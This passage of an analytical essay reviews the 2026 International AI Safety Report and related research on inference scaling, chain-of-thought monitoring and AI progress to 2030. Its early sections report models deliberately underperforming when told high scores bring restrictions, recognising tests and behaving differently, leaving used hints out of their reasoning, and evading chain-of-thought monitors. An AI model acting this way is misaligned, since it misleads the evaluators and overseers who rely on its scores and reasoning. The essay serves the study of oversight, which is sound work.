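so reading the chain has reduced the suspicion only from 20% to 16%. If chains mentioned the hint 95% of the time, a clean chain would reduce it to about 1%. An admission, on the other hand, is useful at either rate. A monitor of this kind is much better at finding some bad behaviour than at certifying that there is none.

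### Why imperfect records can still help

An important limitation of the experiment is that a model barely needs to reason to use a hint. A hint such as "The answer is A" can affect the next token directly. Similarly, a model could copy 57 from a file without writing any steps, but it would struggle to work out 14 × 24 − 31 × 9 without first writing 336 and 279.

This difference is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) by Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues. Its authors come from several competing AI companies, universities and independent organisations. They include Bengio and two of the researchers behind the Anthropic experiment, Benton and Mikulik, who evidently did not think their results made monitoring pointless.

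Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. On sufficiently hard tasks, today's models have to write out intermediate results, because the text serves as their working memory. On easier tasks, they often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. The first reason is stronger, because further training could quite easily change that tendency.

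Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile because ordinary commercial decisions could end it. If developers reward only correct results, the chains might gradually become unreadable. If they reward chains that look good, the text might stop reflecting the reasoning. New designs might also let models do their intermediate work in numbers that never appear as text. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release it.

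R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a mild example of the first danger. DeepSeek's later training made R1's chains of thought easier to read, but they still often left out the hint.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues at Google DeepMind, responds to the doubts about faithfulness. It distinguishes between a chain of thought that justifies an answer afterwards and one that the model needs to compute the answer. When the researchers repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behaviour, the models had to reason in writing, and a monitor could see what they were doing. The models could still obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help from the researchers.

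Both findings can be true. The chain of thought is a poor guide to whether a bank's model considered an applicant's nationality, because a single word in the application can affect the decision without any written reasoning. It is much more useful to a security team checking whether a model is planning a long attack on a computer network, since the plan has too many steps for the model to work out without writing them down.

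The reply's weak point is that "hard" depends on the model. A better model can do more in each pass through the network, so some tasks that need written steps today won't need them later. The argument holds for harmful tasks near the limit of a model's ability, so it has to be tested again on every new model.

### Models that recognise tests

Chains of thought have also exposed a problem with the tests. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that some models may be able to detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. They cite a few demonstrations in which models produced misleading results, for example by doing worse than they could. Nearly all the evidence came from laboratories, and one study found that these abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in actual use.

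The second Key Update focuses on safeguards and does not cover the subject. Bengio and colleagues were more definite in February 2026. They wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They listed this among the year's main developments.

The examples come from o3's chains of thought in two tests. In one, o3 had to answer questions about dangerous subjects after being told that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its abilities. Its chain of thought described the task as a possible test of whether it would do badly on purpose. In the other, testers gave o3 a list of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. Its chain of thought included the sentence "Possibly this is a clue for a policy test."

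Neither report establishes that reasoning training causes models to recognise tests. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues say that more sophisticated reasoning creates new problems for oversight, but they do not connect it specifically to test recognition. In the second edition, their example of test recognition is a reasoning model, and they say research on the causes is at an early stage.

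The problem might seem tied to reasoning models, even if it isn't, because a reasoning model can write that it suspects a test, and researchers can count how often it does so. A model that answers directly might respond to the same clues without leaving any trace. Counts based on chains of thought may also be too low for reasoning models, since these chains often leave out a hint that the model used.

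Two striking excerpts are also weak evidence of how a model generally behaves. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make this objection to much of the research on deceptive AI, comparing it with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They argue that both fields relied too much on anecdotes and too little on controlled experiments. Researchers could address this by giving a model many pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test, and comparing its behavior within each pair.

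Bengio and colleagues cite several experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. This is more worrying than a remark in a chain of thought because the models' scores changed. However, the researchers had told the models about the consequences, and it is unclear how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary test.

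Models' ability to recognise tests weakens the biological risk assessments in particular. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds no definitive evidence of a dangerous ability, the finding depends on the model having done about as well as it could. If the model did worse because it recognised the test, the score understates the risk. This strengthens the case for adding safeguards before the evidence is conclusive.

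More realistic tests would help, because the tasks that prompted suspicion in o3's output were unrealistic, and the output described them as not making sense. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reduced but not eliminated misleading behaviour in tests, and that penalising it can lead to outputs that escape monitoring, a dilemma developers also face with chains of thought.

### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of readable reasoning

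In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish this kind of measurement and had feared such a decline. Seven months earlier, the second edition had listed chain-of-thought monitoring among the effective safeguards.

The decline alone does not show whether Astra needs fewer written steps because it is more capable or whether its training changed what it writes. OpenAI's options depend on the cause. A developer can change a training method that makes chains less informative, but if a model no longer needs to write its steps down, the only ways to regain a written record of its reasoning may be to accept a less capable model or find a new design.

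A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour in Astra than it was in earlier models, so overseers have to rely more on checks of what the model does, such as which files it opens and which websites it contacts. These checks catch problems later, because a log records only what the model has already done, whereas a monitor reading the chain of thought can spot a plan before the model acts on it.

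## The 2026 edition's judgment on inference scaling and progress to 2030

In January 2025, Bengio called inference scaling a possible additional path for AI progress. A year later, in the second edition, Bengio and colleagues say developers have widely adopted it, and credit it with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. They are much less certain about progress to 2030. They think AI could then be about as capable as it was in 2025, or could match or surpass people at mental work, and experts disagree about which is more likely.

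### What the term covers

In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues define inference-time scaling as letting a model use more computing power to write intermediate steps before its final answer, which leaves its weights fixed. But their list of the year's key developments puts this extra computing power under "post-training" techniques, alongside refining a model for specific tasks. In the technical supplement, their example of inference-time scaling is training models on millions of chains of thought that the models generated themselves. This training changes the weights, so the term covers both training and the extra compute at the time of use.

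They add that each step in those chains could be verified. This is wrong for R1, at least, because DeepSeek's program checked only the final answer. Readers who believe developers verify every step will trust the written reasoning too much.

The loose definition of inference scaling makes it hard to tell what the gains are evidence for. Only the s1 chart fits the strict definition, because it shows a single trained model at different levels of inference compute. The other examples compare different models. On FrontierMath, for instance, the best models of 2024 solved under 2% of the problems, while o4-mini later solved roughly 20% and GPT-5 about 25%. Bengio and colleagues stress that the successful models used inference scaling, but these models had also been through new training. The comparison therefore supports a claim about reasoning models as a whole rather than about extra compute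 per question.

The edition is also inconsistent about science. The executive summary lists it among the fields with particularly large gains, but in the chapter on 2030, Bengio and colleagues write that most evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that scientific reasoning is among the areas that need more testing. The second statement is more careful, because a high score on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that a model can answer research questions nobody has answered yet.

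### Costs and limits

Bengio and colleagues write that reasoning systems need more compute in training as well as in use, but they don't estimate how much more. They come closest when they discuss investment, noting that Meta had announced plans to spend $65 billion on infrastructure and OpenAI $500 billion, and that this infrastructure can also be used for inference. They add that research and development takes up most of the compute AI companies pay for, so the cost of the final training run is a poor guide to what a new model costs.

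Models still have limits. One study found that they reason better in languages with plenty of training data. Agents also lose track of long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement can derail them.

On software tasks, models that succeed half the time at 2.5 hours succeed less than a quarter of the time at four hours. (Task length here means the time a human professional would need.) If the chance of failure were the same in every hour, the success rate at four hours would be

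0.5<sup>4/2.5</sup> ≈ 33%

The real decline is steeper, so long tasks must be harder in some way besides giving the model more time to make mistakes. Extra inference compute can help with this only if the model uses it to notice and fix its mistakes.

### A change of emphasis

The October 2025 Key Update attributed the year's advances "primarily" to reasoning training and inference-time enhancements. The second edition's executive summary first says that developers continue to train larger models with better performance, then that they have "further improved" capabilities through inference scaling. Read alone, the summary presents inference scaling as an addition to progress that would have happened anyway.

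Other passages are closer to the Update. A few lines earlier in the same summary, Bengio and colleagues write that new techniques applied after initial training have "driven" the improvement. In the section on how developers build AI, they write that gains have increasingly come from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, "rather than from increasing model size alone".

The emphasis has changed, but the view has not. The Update already stated in its main text that pre-training remained important, and the second edition moves this point to the summary, where ministers are more likely to see it. Bengio and colleagues also dropped the Update's sharpest contrast, between reasoning training and building larger models. "Increasingly" is a safer word than "primarily". If the new methods' share of progress rose from 20% to 40%, gains would increasingly come from them, but most would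 still come from something else.

The new wording fits the evidence better, although no new measurement seems to have prompted it. Bengio and colleagues cite no study that separates the causes for the leading models. Such a study had also become harder to do. In their October essay, they called reasoning models "background infrastructure", and once every leading model has reasoning training, there is no equally advanced model without it for comparison.

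The best evidence for the stronger wording is a comparison in the chapter on 2030. GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute. Bengio and colleagues present this as an example of algorithmic efficiency. But GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the comparison is also an example of reasoning training making up for a smaller training run. One pair of models isn't enough to show what drove progress across the field, and the training compute figures for both are outside estimates.

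### Inference compute in the outlook

The 2026 edition attributes progress to compute, better algorithms and data. It estimates that each year the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold, their training data 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 2- to 6-fold. It mentions that compute can also improve answers when a model is in use but, like the January 2025 edition, gives no growth rate for this use of compute. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers training and inference compute together and describes using more of it as "fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance".

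Even the projection for training compute is unclear. The 2026 edition gives two figures for how much more training compute the largest models could use by 2030, 125 times and roughly 3,000 times. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the two figures probably cover different periods, but the report presents both as the increase by 2030.

The outlook for mathematics is already out of date. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so it would probably do well on the easier ones too.

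Bengio and colleagues think that chips and energy are unlikely to stop the growth of training runs before 2030. They are less sure that funding will keep up. The largest training runs already cost around $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the products do not earn enough, investors may stop paying. This risk is smaller for inference scaling, because customers can pay for inference as they use it, while a developer must pay for a training run before it earns anything.

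Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more AI research. On a test of research engineering, agents did better than people at two-hour tasks but worse at eight-hour ones. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would be repeated within two years. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record.

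### The four scenarios

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the range with four scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy. The paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Hobbs and colleagues drew on advice from Bengio, his writing team and several of his senior advisers, so the paper isn't an independent check on the edition.

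Each scenario includes an estimate of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues start from 137 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of seven months. They also rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. For problem solving, AI scored 2 in late 2024.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | In eight-hour working days | Problem solving |
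|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Half a day | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 6 | 3 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | 72 | 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | More than 90 | 5 |

The fourth column is needed because Hobbs and colleagues count a day as 24 hours. For science questions in the first scenario, for example, they double 741 minutes to 1,482 and call this one day. That is nearly 25 hours of work, or about three working days for a person. The "24 days" in the third scenario are 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. Policymakers who read the figure as about a month of work will badly underestimate what continued progress would mean.

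Progress would stall only if extra compute per question almost entirely stopped helping, and larger models and better training stopped helping too. Hobbs and colleagues doubt that every source of improvement would end, since some new algorithms are likely. They also describe a milder version in which AI becomes a narrow tool. In it, reasoning training continues to improve mathematics and coding, raising the problem-solving score to 3, but the gains don't spread to other work.

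If progress slowed, inference scaling would still improve models, but by less for each dollar spent. Models would get better at well-defined problems, while their reasoning would remain brittle elsewhere. Investors would see lower returns, so computing power would grow more slowly.

For progress to continue, an agent that now succeeds half the time on a 137-minute task would have to succeed half the time on tasks about 250 times as long. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task, that hourly risk would have to fall from about 26% to 0.12%. Longer chains of thought alone would not achieve this. The agent would have to catch nearly all of its errors and remember what it had done over the equivalent of months of human work. Hobbs and colleagues list both error correction and memory among the problems that developers would need to overcome.

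In the fourth scenario, AI would also have to help improve AI. An early example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has models propose many algorithms, tests them automatically and has the models vary the best ones. This is inference scaling with a reliable checker, and it has improved several algorithms used in AI systems. It works best when a test is quick and needs few resources. Many ideas about training require large experiments to test, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure how much this slow feedback would limit acceleration.

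The 10% in this scenario is, as Hobbs and colleagues admit, rather arbitrary. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% it would arrive in 2034. The formula also can't hold for long. Doublings that start at seven months and shrink by 10% each time add up to only

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

after which the predicted task length would be infinite.

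Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they report that the experts they consulted expected AI performance in 2030 to match the two middle ones. The experts also found a wide range of outcomes plausible. Bengio and colleagues left out this expectation and wrote that there is little consensus about which trajectory is most likely. Both statements can be true, but readers of the edition might give the extreme scenarios more weight than the experts did.

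### Why reasoning training can't keep growing so fast

The clearest argument that the recent gains are partly temporary comes from a 2025 Epoch AI estimate, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce. OpenAI claimed to have used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released the two models four months apart. Growth this fast is possible while reasoning training is a small part of total compute. Once it takes up much of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected this to happen around 2026.

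Suppose a developer has 100 units of training compute and uses 1 of them for reasoning training. The total grows fourfold a year, and the compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months but never exceeds half the total.

| Month | Total training compute | Reasoning training | Share of total | Growth in reasoning training over four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
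| 4 | 159 | 10 | 6% | 10 times |
| 8 | 252 | 100 | 40% | 10 times |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 2 times |
| 16 | 635 | 317 | 50% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 1,008 | 504 | 50% | 1.6 times |
| 24 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 1.6 times |

If every tenfold increase in reasoning training adds 10 points to a test score, the developer gains 23 points in the first year and 6 in the second, even though its total budget quadruples in both years. The gains shrink because reasoning training can no longer grow faster than the total budget, but to an outsider the method would seem to have stopped working.

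Reasoning training also takes compute away from pre-training. If it takes half the compute budget, pre-training has half as much to use, a loss equal to about six months of growth at fourfold a year.

The date of the limit is much less certain than its existence. Hobbs and colleagues write in their main text that reasoning compute grows tenfold a year, but the note to their chart relies on the tenfold jump in four months. In the example, reasoning training reaches half the budget in under nine months at the faster rate, but would take more than four years at tenfold a year. The date also depends on the starting share. R1's reasoning training cost about 5% as much as training V3, so two more tenfold increases would have made it five times as expensive as V3.

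### Rising costs and missing checks

Toby Ord has emphasised the cost of inference scaling. With logarithmic returns, a company that has gone from one cent to ten dollars per answer must spend $10,000 per answer to repeat the improvement, so its customers need questions worth that much. Some questions in drug research or chip design might be, but most chatbot questions are not. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

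Another obstacle is that developers can automatically check answers in only a few fields. Bengio and colleagues give creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses as examples of work that is hard or impossible to verify. If developers train models on the models' own unchecked output in such fields, errors can build up from one generation to the next, a problem researchers call model collapse.

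Hobbs and colleagues write that gains from reasoning training seem to generalise less well than gains from pre-training, though gains in mathematics might still carry over to other work. To predict text from the whole internet, a model has to learn a little about nearly everything, whereas rewards for mathematics answers do not directly train it to negotiate a contract.

### Ways to make the gains last

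Falling costs are the simplest answer to Ord's argument. According to Hobbs and colleagues, computing hardware's performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year. Together, these gains would give a developer about 3.9 times as much effective inference compute per dollar each year, or ten times as much about every 20 months. In the example where each tenfold increase adds 10 points, that is about 6 points a year with no increase in spending. Progress can therefore continue despite logarithmic returns, as long as costs keep falling exponentially.

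The same rate would also make the third OECD scenario affordable. If an agent's token use grows in proportion to the length of its tasks, tasks 250 times as long need 250 times as many tokens. Costs falling by a factor of 3.9 a year would offset that increase in about four years. This estimate is optimistic, because the cost per token rises as the text gets longer and the easiest savings may come first.

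Developers can also pay for expensive reasoning once and then train a model on the results. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, it will solve about 63% of the problems at least once, and a developer with a reliable way to check the answers can train the next model on the correct ones. At $2 per million tokens and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the attempts would cost $200,000 for 100,000 problems, compared with $2 billion for a billion customer questions.

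If the new model then solves most of those problems at the first attempt, the developer can repeat the process with harder ones. The process fails when no attempt succeeds. Yue and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning barely extends what a model can solve with many attempts, which suggests that the process will eventually fail unless the base models also improve.

Using more kinds of reward is the most important of these possibilities and also the least certain. Experts can judge work that a simple program cannot. Hobbs and colleagues cite an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the best AI system's work as good as or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. A developer could use such grades as rewards, but they would be very expensive. If grading one answer takes half an hour at $50 an hour, grading the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero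 wrote in training would cost about $130 million, compared with $202,000 for the compute DeepSeek used in that training.

At that price, developers will mostly have to use other models as graders. This works only if the grader is hard to fool, and DeepSeek's attempt to reward helpfulness this way shows how it can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues say separate verifier models could extend the method to harder fields, but describe this as largely theoretical. OpenAI's Olympiad proofs, written in ordinary language, are a hopeful sign.

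Part of the speed of the gains in 2024 and 2025 was therefore probably temporary, because reasoning training could grow from a very small base only once. The gains should last, and falling costs should allow more. Whether further gains extend beyond mathematics and programming depends mainly on better ways of judging answers, and neither the 2026 edition nor the OECD paper has much evidence on that.

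### What the trends showed in 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Reasoning training is an obvious possible cause, but the timing fits only roughly, since o1-preview came out five months after the change. Better base models or other post-training may have started the acceleration, or the estimated date may be slightly off.

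Progress on the index had not slowed again by 2026, which suggests that reasoning models brought more than a one-time jump. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The limit Epoch AI expected on reasoning training had not visibly slowed progress by then. This doesn't disprove the limit, because developers could have made up for it with larger models or better algorithms.

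By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete grew even faster than the OECD scenarios assumed. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The 2026 edition's doubling time of seven months is close to the longer-term average, so it already described the recent trend poorly when the edition came out.

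According to Hobbs and colleagues, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people 217 minutes with a 50% success rate in August 2025. One doubling in seven months would bring that to about seven hours by March 2026. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. On this measure, AI was ahead of all four scenarios, including the one in which progress accelerates, and well past the four hours at which progress stalls in the first scenario. Progress could still stop later at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

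METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so results from the newest models can't establish an exact growth rate. In March 2026 it corrected its estimates for recent models downward by up to 20%, which is too little to change the comparison with the scenarios. Its tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear goals and no need to coordinate with colleagues, and the 50% success rate it uses is far below what most employers would accept. The trend also doesn't isolate the contribution of inference scaling, because newer models differ in size, training and scaffolding too.

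By the summer of 2026, the second edition was apparently still the series' latest assessment of inference scaling. The Australian government's page for the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), last updated on 1 June 2026, mentions only the two Key Updates of 2025.
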